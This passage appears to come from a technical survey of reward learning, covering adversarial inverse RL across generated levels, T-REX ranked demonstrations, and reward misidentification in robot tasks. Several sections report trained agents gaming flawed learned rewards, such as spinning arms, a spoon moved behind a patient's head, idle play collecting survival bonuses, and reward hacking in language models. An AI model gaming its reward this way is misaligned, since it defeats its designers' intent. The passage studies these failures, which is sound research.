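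Two further tests support this explanation. Żołna and colleagues collected 25 extra demonstrations that they kept out of training. The discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but stayed below 0.5 for the new ones, so it was classifying skilled human behaviour as the agent's. They also restarted the agent's practice from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could not use those positions to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. The agent then did much better, even though its evaluation still used new positions.

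Ordinary regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting fine detail, helps little here because the discriminator has to locate the red block to judge whether the arm is lifting it, and a network that can locate one block can locate the others. Żołna and colleagues instead penalised the discriminator whenever it could distinguish the expert from the agent by the first ten frames of an episode, before either had done anything useful. With the extra blocks present, this raised the score to about 180. The method requires the designer to know which part of the data is uninformative about the task, which is easy for early frames but can be harder for other differences.

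### Learning on seed levels

Sestini and colleagues drew a small number n of levels from the generator, recorded one demonstration in each, and confined the agent to those levels while AIRL learned the reward. Because the demonstrator and the agent played the same levels, counting objects no longer distinguished their play. The researchers then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it with the full generator. They scored that agent by the true reward, which makes this a retraining test in held-out levels.

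The n seed levels no longer need to cover the range of levels the generator produces, but there must still be enough of them that learning a general rule is easier than memorising the right squares in each one.

They also changed AIRL's training in several ways:

- They rescaled the reward to a mean of zero and a small fixed spread, because its scale otherwise drifts with every discriminator update.
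- They updated the agent three to five times for each discriminator update and mixed in experience from earlier agents, to give the discriminator more varied behaviour.
- They kept a reward from before the end of training, since the last one may have overfitted. The paper gives no rule for choosing it.
- They ran every episode for a fixed number of steps, so that the agent couldn't escape negative rewards by ending the episode early.

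The rescaling and the repeated agent updates come from *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018). Tucker and colleagues found that more samples of the agent's behaviour reduced the discriminator's overfitting but did not eliminate it. In tests by Sestini and colleagues, the two changes made training more stable and improved results on most tasks.

### The experiments

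The first test used MiniGrid, a family of simple gridworlds. Each level has two or three rooms connected by doors, placed at random on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent gets 1 point for each step it spends at the goal, within a 30-step limit. The other three tests used DeepCrawl, a dungeon game on a 10-by-10 grid with 20-step episodes. In Potions, the agent earns 1 point for each red potion and loses half a point for any other item. In Maze, it earns 10 points for each step near a goal behind obstacles. In Ranged Attack, it earns 1 point each time it attacks an enemy from a distance.

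"Plain AIRL" in the table learned the reward while the agent practised on the full generator, with demonstrations from random levels.

| Task | Seed levels for near-expert play | Plain AIRL, 100 demonstrations | Plain AIRL, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 40 | poor | near expert |
| Potions | 20 | poor | similar to seed levels |
| Maze | 20 | poor | similar to seed levels |
| Ranged Attack | 10 | poor | still worse than seed levels |

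With 30 seed levels in MiniGrid, the agent learned to play those 30 well, but the reward was of little use on the full generator. Training succeeded with 40 seed levels, while plain AIRL with 40 demonstrations failed. The two differed only in where the agent practised, so the number of demonstrations can't explain the success.

The discriminator's loss, a measure of its classification error, showed the problem during training. A discriminator that can't separate expert from agent has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, per step. With 40 demonstrations and the full generator, the loss quickly fell to zero. This drop is a useful warning sign because detecting it doesn't require the true reward. It is ambiguous on its own, though, because an agent that performs very badly is also easy to recognise. Held-out demonstrations like those of Żołna and colleagues would help distinguish the two cases.

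Sestini and colleagues credit the shaping term h for the reward's success on new levels. When they removed it, the agent did worse even on the seed levels. A simpler explanation for that drop is that removing h makes the discriminator less able to describe the expert. To match the expert, f has to depend on the action, and g(s) alone doesn't provide that dependence. The term h(s′) adds it because different actions lead to different next states. Since they ran this comparison on the seed levels, it also gives no direct evidence about transfer.

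Their last comparison was with GAIL. These are average true rewards per episode on the full generator:

| Method | MiniGrid | Potions | Maze | Ranged Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, 40 seed levels (MiniGrid) or 20 (DeepCrawl) | 12.19 | 3.78 | 141.87 | 2.30 |
| GAIL, same number of levels | 9.00 | 1.71 | 33.77 | 1.01 |
| GAIL, 100 levels | 9.21 | 2.38 | 66.00 | 1.11 |

This comparison gives AIRL an advantage because its agent trained on the full generator, while the GAIL policy trained on at most 100 levels. As the CoinRun results suggest, some of the gap probably comes from GAIL training on fewer levels. Training an agent on the true reward in only the seed levels would have shown how much of the gap this explains.

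Still, the main reason to learn a reward is that an agent can then practise in new levels, and here 10 to 40 levels were enough to learn one. Policies in CoinRun and Procgen needed hundreds or thousands, although those games are more complex and their agents worked from images. In MiniGrid and DeepCrawl, the reward network received a map that labels each tile by type, so it never had to learn what a goal or a potion looks like.

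The demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward, which play more consistently than people do. Sestini and colleagues also used the true reward to score the new agents, which is how they found that 40 levels worked in MiniGrid and 30 didn't. Someone without a true reward would have to guess the number, which they name as a disadvantage of the method. The results cover four small tasks in two environments. They are good evidence that mismatched levels can ruin a learned reward, but weaker evidence that a few dozen seed levels will be enough elsewhere.

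### Does an AIRL reward really transfer?

The seed-level method depends on AIRL's reward working outside the levels where it was learned, and researchers have disputed since 2018 whether it does. Fu and colleagues' theorem covers new transition laws over the same states. A new level contains new states, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the value of g there depends on how the network extrapolates.

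In practice, that extrapolation can be poor. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* that AIRL overfitted its training maze and its reward failed in a mirrored copy. Limiting how much information the discriminator could extract from its input gave a smoother reward that transferred more reliably. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods, the family that includes AIRL, gave high rewards only close to the demonstrated states. Their alternative, which adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the demonstrations, succeeded more than twice as often in difficult new situations.

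*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) also casts doubt on the ant result. Arnob used a more data-efficient variant of AIRL and couldn't retrain a disabled ant on the learned reward. He suggested that the particular leg lengths in Fu and colleagues' test may have made relearning easier.

A more basic criticism is that the rewards often fail even when the environment stays the same. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) trained new agents from scratch on rewards from modern adversarial methods, in the environments the demonstrations came from, and the agents consistently fell short of the expert. Older IRL methods trained the agent to completion after every change to the reward, so the final reward had already been shown to train an agent well. GAIL and AIRL train the agent for only a few steps after each change, so by the end their reward only has to guide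 an agent that is already skilled. McKinney and colleagues suspected the same problem on HalfCheetah. Fu and colleagues' derivation assumes that the agent is already optimal for the current reward, which a few steps don't ensure.

Sapora and colleagues got better results by averaging several reward models, resetting the agent at random during training and using a steadier loss. Sestini and colleagues mixed in experience from earlier agents, which serves a similar purpose.

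The most detailed defence is by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They blame the algorithm that trains the agent. Many critics had used soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds its own bonus for unpredictable actions. Zhang and colleagues show that if the expert's policy was optimal without such a bonus, the learned reward picks up an extra term:

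γα E[log π_E(a′ | s′)]

α is the size of the bonus, and the average is over the next state and the expert's action there. The term depends on the old transition law, so it can mislead an agent under a new one. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Sestini and colleagues had also used, and then training the new agent with SAC.

This combination did well in all five of their transfer tests, three between mazes and two with altered ants, and nearly matched SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. These results weaken the earlier criticisms that relied on SAC, but Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 to a million steps of expert data, whereas 40 demonstrations in MiniGrid contain at most 1,200 steps.

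Their theoretical defence is less convincing. They point out, correctly, that linked states aren't enough when transitions are random, because an agent that can't choose between two next states reveals nothing about their relative value. In place of that condition they propose

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. But the chessboard from the previous section satisfies this whenever the expert's moves can eventually lead from any square to any other, and its reward is still ambiguous between white and black squares. The proof shows that only a constant potential leaves the *reward* unchanged. What matters is which potentials leave the expert's *policy* unchanged, and on the chessboard some of those are not constant.

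*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) adds that the condition almost always holds in large environments with random transition probabilities, and concludes that AIRL isn't at fault. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the condition doesn't guarantee a transferable reward. The paper's experiments with PPO defend AIRL better than this argument does.

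### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work still finds adversarial rewards fragile when demonstrations cover few layouts. *TW-CRL* (2025) used a maze in which every demonstration had its goal in the same cell, but the agent trained and was tested with goals in one, three or any of the cells. GAIL's average return was 159 with one goal cell, 60 with three and 55 with any. The paper's own method, which learns a reward from both successful and failed attempts, had average returns of 253, 240 and 221.

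In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested methods on nine navigation and manipulation tasks with varied starting positions and, in most of them, varied object positions. The learner had a few demonstrations of the task itself and many of related tasks. On these tasks, learning a reward by the standard adversarial methods worked less well than copying the expert. GAIL succeeded in 36 percent of attempts and a multi-task version of AIRL in 26 percent, while the best form of behavioural cloning reached 41 percent. Liu and Zhang's own method reached 81 percent by using the related tasks to recognise expert behaviour and adding a reward for moving back towards states the expert had visited.

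These scores come from agents that trained alongside the reward, so they are weak evidence of whether a new agent could reuse it. In both papers the agent also practised in more situations than the expert had demonstrated, which is the mismatch that seed levels remove. With 200 demonstrations of the task, much of the difference disappeared. On five of the tasks, Liu and Zhang's method then averaged 85 percent, while cloning, GAIL and another imitation method averaged 70 percent.

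Writing the reward as a program instead of a neural network may also help. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate rewards as short Python programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that do best on AIRL's loss. One test gave the system eight expert and eight negative trajectories for each of 20 task types in BabyAI, a procedurally generated gridworld with written instructions. The resulting rewards also separated expert from non-expert behaviour in trajectories not used in the search. A program can still pick up an accidental feature of the levels, but a line of code that counts objects is much easier to find and delete than the same rule inside a neural network.

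## Can a reward be learned from ranked play in procedurally generated games?

Adversarial methods learn a reward by contrasting an expert with an agent, so anything that separates the two can end up in the reward. With ranked demonstrations, someone instead records play of mixed quality and orders the recordings from worst to best, and the learner looks for a reward that explains the order. The demonstrators don't need to be good, and no agent has to be trained while the reward is learned. However, something other than good play may also rise with rank, and the reward could pick that up instead.

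### How T-REX works

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation. A neural network scores each observation, and a trajectory's total R is the sum of its scores. For every pair in which trajectory j outranks trajectory i, training reduces the loss

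L = −log [exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the ranking in place of a person's choice between two clips. Flawless demonstrations can never rule out a reward of zero everywhere, but that reward makes both orderings of a pair equally likely, so any ranked pair is evidence against it.

Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes images as input. T-REX therefore cuts the trajectories into short snippets and trains on pairs of those. A snippet from a better trajectory always counts as better than one from a worse trajectory. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. They also required the better trajectory's snippet to start no earlier than the other. This improved the results, which they suggest is partly because it encourages rewards that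 rise as the game progresses. Some reward models for robots are designed to score progress. *TROFI* (2025) still uses T-REX's loss and partial trajectories to add rewards to previously collected data.

In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, the same group (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to expect that few rankings are enough. They showed that if each comparison cuts the set of possible rewards at random, it removes about half of what is left, so seven comparisons would remove about 99 percent. But 6,000 pairs of snippets from only twelve recordings rule out far fewer rewards than 6,000 random cuts would. If the screen happens to get darker as play improves in all twelve, no number of snippets from them will separate darkness from good play.

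### How a snippet gets the wrong label

Suppose a game gives 1 point for each fruit and takes 1 away for anything else the player eats. Two players record a game each, and T-REX cuts both recordings into quarters:

| Recording | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Y ranks higher, so every quarter of Y counts as better than every quarter of X. This is wrong for the first quarters, where X earned 3 points and Y earned none. Under the true reward, Y's first quarter has only a 5 percent chance of being the better one, so training penalises the true reward.

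The rule about starting times leaves ten pairs. The true reward agrees with the label in five of them, disagrees in three and ties in two. A reward model that ignores fruit and gives 1 point to the first quarter, 2 to the second and so on agrees with six labels and ties on the other four. Its average loss is 0.40, compared with 0.84 for the true reward, and rescaling the true reward doesn't close the gap.

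Without the rule there would be sixteen pairs. The clock would be right in six and wrong in six, while the true reward would be right in ten and wrong in four. With many recordings, some of the wrong labels cancel out because better trajectories contain better snippets on average, but the clock keeps its advantage because the rule builds it into every pair.

Sparse rewards make the labels even less informative. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* explains that in CoinRun, the only reward comes from collecting the coin, which also ends the level. A successful run of 200 steps contains 151 possible 50-step snippets, and only the last one includes the coin. Nearly every label therefore ranks one snippet above another when both have zero reward.

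### Twelve demonstrations in Atari

T-REX did well in its original tests despite this. For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded twelve games by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward model. New agents trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in seven games, scoring 221 points against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro, a racing game. In Hero, the agent scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are for the best of three training runs.

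The method also tolerated errors in the ranking. Online workers who compared the recordings agreed with the true order in 59 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and the agents still beat the best demonstration in five games. The agent scored almost nothing in Enduro, which had the least accurate labels.

An agent can score well even when its learned reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the agent scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The agent had found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge that wasn't in any of the demonstrations.

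### Four Procgen games

Atari games repeat the same levels in the same order, so these results can't show whether a reward learned from ranked play works in new levels. In 2020, Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick, a team at the AI Safety Camp for early-career researchers, tried to find out with four of the Procgen games from Cobbe and colleagues. Their report, *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, is unfinished, with placeholders for the plots and almost no numerical results.

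The games were CoinRun; StarPilot, a shooter; Fruitbot, in which the player eats fruit and avoids other items; and BigFish, in which a small fish grows by eating others. For each game, the team trained an agent on the true reward and saved copies during training. They then recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level and played by a randomly chosen copy, and kept 500 for testing. From the other 1,500, they drew 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 at random to fit a reward model, and repeated this five times for each number.

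The team expected models trained on small sets of demonstrations to overfit and those trained on larger sets to do better. The report leaves open whether that happened, but the learned rewards were disappointing overall. The models were fairly accurate at picking the snippet from the better trajectory, but their correlation with the true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. In exploratory runs, new agents trained on these rewards played very poorly. The team also tried to evaluate the rewards with EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, but couldn't integrate it into their code.

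A learned reward can have decent accuracy but correlate badly with the true reward because this accuracy test uses the same inherited labels as the training. In the fruit example, the clock is consistent with every label, but its correlation with the true reward is 1 in recording Y and −0.94 in recording X.

The task may also have been harder than in Atari because each demonstration came from a different level, so a high total could reflect an easy level as well as good play. With only twelve recordings, a network could even memorise what each level looks like and score it by its demonstration's rank, which would fit every snippet label. The discriminators that recognised the expert's levels by counting objects used a similar shortcut. Recording players of different skill on the same level would remove it.

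### What the team suspected

When Makiievskyi and colleagues plotted the predicted rewards for sample demonstrations, they found that early steps got negative rewards and later steps got gradually higher ones. The running total of such rewards falls and then rises in a U shape. They concluded that the model was barely learning anything about the game and might just be giving more reward to later steps. T-REX's rule about starting times would encourage this if their reimplementation kept it, but they don't mention the rule.

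It was unclear how the model could tell early steps from late ones in levels it had never seen. The team suspected it used the backgrounds, because Procgen draws them from a fixed set, but they hadn't yet tested this by removing them. The explanation works only if the visible part of the background changes as the agent moves, since an unchanging background can't indicate how far the agent has progressed. The games also contain other clues, such as the player's fish growing in BigFish and the coin coming into view only near the end in CoinRun.

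To check whether the varied levels caused the problem, the team also arranged levels in fixed sequences that imitate Atari. They had no solid results when they wrote their report.

The learned rewards did become much better in several games when the team replaced the inherited labels with the true reward of each snippet. This suggests that bad labels caused much of the failure and that the network could learn from these images. The change isn't a practical fix, because it requires the true reward. But a person who watches two short clips and judges each by what happens in it provides similar information, and the team considered going back to older methods that work this way. The README of their code repository, lzil's *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, lists the only two reward-learning architectures they had time to investigate.

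Even with true snippet rewards, the Fruitbot model's predicted reward went up when the agent ate fruit but didn't go down when it ate something else. An agent trained on such a reward has no reason to avoid the bad items. The team's first explanation was that trained agents rarely eat bad items, so the demonstrations contained few examples of it. They weren't satisfied with that, because they had deliberately included poor players, and adding more in preliminary runs didn't help. They also couldn't rule out a programming error.

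### Did the Atari agents only learn to survive?

After these results, Makiievskyi and colleagues reread the T-REX paper and found little evidence that its agents had learned anything beyond staying alive longer. In many Atari games, an agent that survives longer also scores more.

T-REX is likely to reward the agent just for surviving. It usually compares snippets of equal length, so a constant added to every step's reward cancels out, and the rankings can't determine whether the reward for an ordinary step should be positive or negative. Before training the agent, T-REX passes each reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. This makes every step's reward positive, so surviving longer always adds reward.

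The method's authors had already raised this concern in their second 2019 paper. It introduces D-REX, which clones the demonstrator's policy, adds more and more random actions to the clone, and ranks the resulting games by how little noise they contain. Brown and colleagues compared it with an agent that earned 1 point for every step it survived:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 point per step |
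|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better in every game except Pong. The clearest cases are Enduro and Seaquest, where the episode continues even if the agent does nothing, so a bonus for surviving is useless. Results on simulated robots are also evidence that the learned rewards capture more than survival. On HalfCheetah, every demonstration lasted 1,000 steps, so survival can't explain why T-REX's agent ran 46.9 units when the best of the weakest demonstrations had covered 12.5.

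But an agent rewarded only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, three of the six Atari games where D-REX did. Playing better than the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence of having learned the task in those games. D-REX also had help from four added recordings of an agent doing nothing, which were ranked last. Without them, the learned reward often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen to collect it.

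*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) measured how badly a learned reward can misjudge a policy, using a Bayesian version of T-REX and the same twelve demonstrations per game. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acts had an average predicted return of 102.5 but scored 0 in the real game, while the best trained policy they compared had a predicted return of 57.6 and scored 2,587. The idle policy earned only about one-nineteenth as much learned reward per step, but it lasted 34 times as long, so its total was higher.

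The problem disappears when all recordings have the same length. The learned reward correctly ranked four 1,000-step games of Beam Rider played by people, from best to worst: a good player, a bad player, someone who pretended to play but avoided hitting enemies, and someone who flew into enemy fire. The reward therefore reflected something about good play as well as a bonus for survival.

The bonus is more harmful in CoinRun because, as in layout A, success ends the episode. With a bonus of 0.5 per step, an agent that reaches the coin after 200 steps collects a total of 100, while one that stands somewhere safe until the 1,000-step limit collects 500. The fixed episode length that Sestini and colleagues used would remove this incentive to wait.

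Rankings have worked better in simpler generated environments. Brown and colleagues also tested their Bayesian method on randomly generated gridworlds with a small set of reward features. With more than five ranked but imperfect demonstrations, it did about as well as standard Bayesian IRL did with the same number of optimal ones. When both methods had more than five demonstrations, all optimal, Bayesian IRL did much better. Rankings therefore seem most useful when good demonstrations are hard to get. These gridworlds are an easier test than Procgen, because a reward built from given features can't depend on a background or a clock unless someone includes it as a feature.

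## How does an accurate-looking reward model produce a bad policy?

The Procgen reward models were fairly accurate at picking the snippet from the better trajectory, yet the agents trained on them played badly. Wrong labels explain much of that failure, but it can happen even when every label is right. Policy training searches for the behaviour with the highest score, which may be very different from the ordinary behaviour used to test the reward model's accuracy, and the highest scores are often mistakes by the reward model.

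*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but produces a bad policy when an agent optimises it. A common cause is *causal confusion*, in which the model relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with reward in the training data but doesn't cause it.

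### How the search finds the mistakes

One simulated robot has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. In most of the training recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, where the absolute distance to the mouth and the signed distance give the same ranking. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the absolute distance starts to grow again, while the signed distance keeps falling and becomes negative. The network learned to reward a low signed distance, so the robot got a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

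A simple calculation shows why accuracy doesn't reveal this. Suppose each recording ends at a random distance of up to 10 cm from the mouth, 95 percent of them in front and 5 percent behind, and closer is always better. A reward based on signed distance ranks two recordings correctly whenever both end in front, which is 90.25 percent of pairs. When only one ends behind, in 9.5 percent of pairs, the reward always ranks that one higher and is right half the time. When both end behind, it is always wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 95 percent, even though it gives its highest score to a spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach. Removing every recording that ends behind the head would raise the accuracy to 100 percent without correcting the reward.

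Policy optimisation itself causes a *distribution shift*. When the reward model is fitted, a mistake about rare states adds little to the loss. But if the model scores those states too highly, the agent learns to visit them often. The reward model is usually frozen by then, so nothing corrects the mistake.

### Three robots and 52,326 comparisons

Tien and colleagues tested reward models under favourable conditions. They recorded 324 trajectories from an expert agent trained on the true reward, replacing between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward to label every pair of trajectories, which gave 52,326 comparisons. The reward model's input included everything needed to compute the true reward. Finally, they trained new agents on the learned reward for a million steps and compared them with agents trained on the true reward.

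In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. Feeding is the spoon task, and in Itch Scratching a robot has to scratch a spot on a person's arm. These are averages over three runs:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. In both tasks, the reward model had correctly given similar-looking failures in the recordings lower scores than successes.

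Tien and colleagues checked whether the training algorithm was at fault by scoring both sets of agents with the learned reward. In Reacher, the spinning agents scored 45.0 and the agents trained on the true reward scored 3.4. The scores were 277 and 124 in Feeding, and 16.6 and 10.3 in Itch Scratching. The algorithm had therefore optimised the learned reward successfully, but that reward gave higher scores to the worse behaviour.

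On HalfCheetah, the running robot, the same check indicated a problem with the training instead. With 52,326 comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward scored 191 under it, while the much faster agents trained on the true reward scored 816. Better training on the learned reward would therefore probably help. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah's reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

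### Distractors, noise and missing information

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force the arm uses. The reward model also received other inputs, including joint angles and angular velocities. In the recordings, fast rotation correlated very slightly with high reward, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The agent then spun so much faster than in any recording that even this small weight produced a large score. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the task needs.

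Noisy labels also made the agents far worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The noisy labels came from a simulated person who chose between trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one, and fewer than 3 percent of them were wrong. Some models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy produced worse agents than models that had trained on less data and reached 98.5 percent. In Feeding, when EPIC distance was measured on the recordings, the rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels, but they were further from it on the states that agents visited.

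The third problem is missing information. When the Feeding reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent. An agent with the same limited view still succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward. So the agent didn't need to observe the food, but the reward model did. (The 97 percent is well above the 60 percent in the main experiment, probably because this version used a larger network. Feeding was the only task in which larger networks kept helping.)

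A reward model can also fail when its inputs contain all the information it needs. In Itch Scratching, positions and forces were in principle enough to determine whether a scratch had happened, but the reward model didn't learn to do this even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched.

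### When success and failure rise together

A policy's success rate can rise even when its reward is flawed. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer, a pretrained model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own task-completion signal instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

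Their explanation starts from a standard formula for an agent that maximises reward but pays a cost for moving away from its initial behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / τ)

τ is the weight of that cost, so a lower τ means stronger optimisation. Suppose a robot initially fumbles in 80 percent of attempts, opens the right drawer in 10 percent and opens the wrong one in 10 percent, and the reward model scores these outcomes 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7.

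| Optimisation | Fumbles | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| τ = 0.5 | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.5% | 73% | 27% |
| τ = 0.02 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

The reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, but moderate optimisation still makes wrong-drawer failures more than twice as common, because they score far above the fumbles they replace. If the scores for the two drawers were swapped, success would rise from 10 to 27 percent and then fall below 1 percent as optimisation increased.

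Robometer's overall accuracy hid the problem because most failures were easy to recognise. A random success outscored a random failure 85 percent of the time, but it outscored a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time. The effect also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent of 120 trials. Luo and colleagues removed most of it in simulation by re-rendering each attempt with the objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places. That requires a model of the scene. Their main check is simpler, and consists of scoring the untrained policy's attempts and looking for failures that score well above the attempts they would replace.

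Researchers have measured the rise and fall of true reward most carefully in language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the limit and may lower the true reward. With p = 1, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raises the limit by only about a quarter. The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are unrelated, which is too pessimistic for a robot whose states resemble each other. But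 a formula of this form closely fitted the paper's experiments with language models. It suggests that a reward learned from little data supports only a little optimisation.

### What carries over to a few demonstrations

The experiments by Tien and colleagues used comparisons of synthetic trajectories, not human demonstrations, and they had far more data than a handful of demonstrations provides. Nor did they test the rewards in new layouts. Their closest evidence on scarce data comes from repeating the experiment with fewer recordings. Each cell gives the agents' success rate, followed by the reward model's test accuracy:

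| Task | 40 recordings (780 pairs) | 120 recordings (7,140 pairs) | 324 recordings (52,326 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4%; 93.9% | 5%; 96.2% | 10%; 96.6% |
| Feeding | 6%; 89.1% | 44%; 96.0% | 60%; 97.6% |
| Itch Scratching | 0%; 86.9% | 0.3%; 91.8% | 1.3%; 92.8% |

More data helped a lot in Feeding and hardly at all in the other two tasks. With 40 recordings, all three rewards were nearly useless, although their accuracy might still look acceptable. The recordings deliberately included poor and random behaviour, so a few expert demonstrations would probably contain even less evidence about bad states.

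Inverse reinforcement learning can catch some bad rewards that learning from a fixed set of comparisons can miss. A reward that favours holding the spoon behind the head would conflict with an expert's demonstrations, and training an agent during fitting can reveal that conflict. This check covers only the demonstrated environments, which is why a lava penalty of 2 fitted layout A but failed in layout D. In a new level, the agent searches among states that the demonstrations didn't cover, so the reward can fail there for the same reason as in Feeding.

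### What reduces reward misidentification?

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for leaving the states in the recordings, but the results got worse. They tested four penalty strengths and used a classifier to estimate how far the agent had moved from those states. The agent apparently found behaviour that exploited errors in both the classifier and the reward model. Penalties for language models don't have this weakness when they compare the exact probabilities of the old and new policies.

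Another option is to collect new labels as the agent changes. Tien and colleagues did this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons involving ten new trajectories each time, but the agents still performed poorly. Results for language models are more encouraging. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) improved summaries and chatbot answers by repeatedly refitting the reward model, giving more weight to old examples that the current policy is likely to produce. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

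Choosing the comparisons carefully may be more efficient. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six gridworld tasks with deliberate spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. If the agent stops at the goal in most recordings, a reward model can learn to reward calm water, and an agent trained on that model can stop anywhere, not just at the goal.

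IMPEC selects the recording whose rank would be most informative about the reward, then collects comparisons until it finds that recording's place in a sorted list. The order of the list implies further comparisons, so if A beats B and B beats C, nobody has to compare A with C. With a budget of 300 questions, IMPEC's average return in a lava task was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. Four of the six tasks showed gains, with p-values from 0.01 to 0.10, and the other two showed no clear benefit. In a separate set of 25 runs, IMPEC failed twice and the ordinary method six times, a difference that could be due to chance.

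The ordinary method needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent, so sorting seems to save effort. But sorting can help only if some recordings separate the real goal from the spurious feature. If every stop in the recordings is at the goal, no choice of comparisons will show that calm water is irrelevant.

A person can also state the reason for a choice. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a task where a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. An ordinary model using camera images judged 83 percent of comparisons correctly, but only 17 percent after the colours were swapped. Training on four related tasks, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one, raised accuracy after the swap to 53 percent. Adding the reason "the cube is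 larger", and requiring the part of the model's representation that matches this reason to account for each choice, raised it to 96 percent.

Agents trained on these rewards also did better with the colours swapped. But the labels and reasons were synthetic, and real people's reasons may be vague or wrong. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach for language models, separating features that should determine the reward from those that shouldn't, such as answer length.

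### When the reward is right and the agent learns another goal

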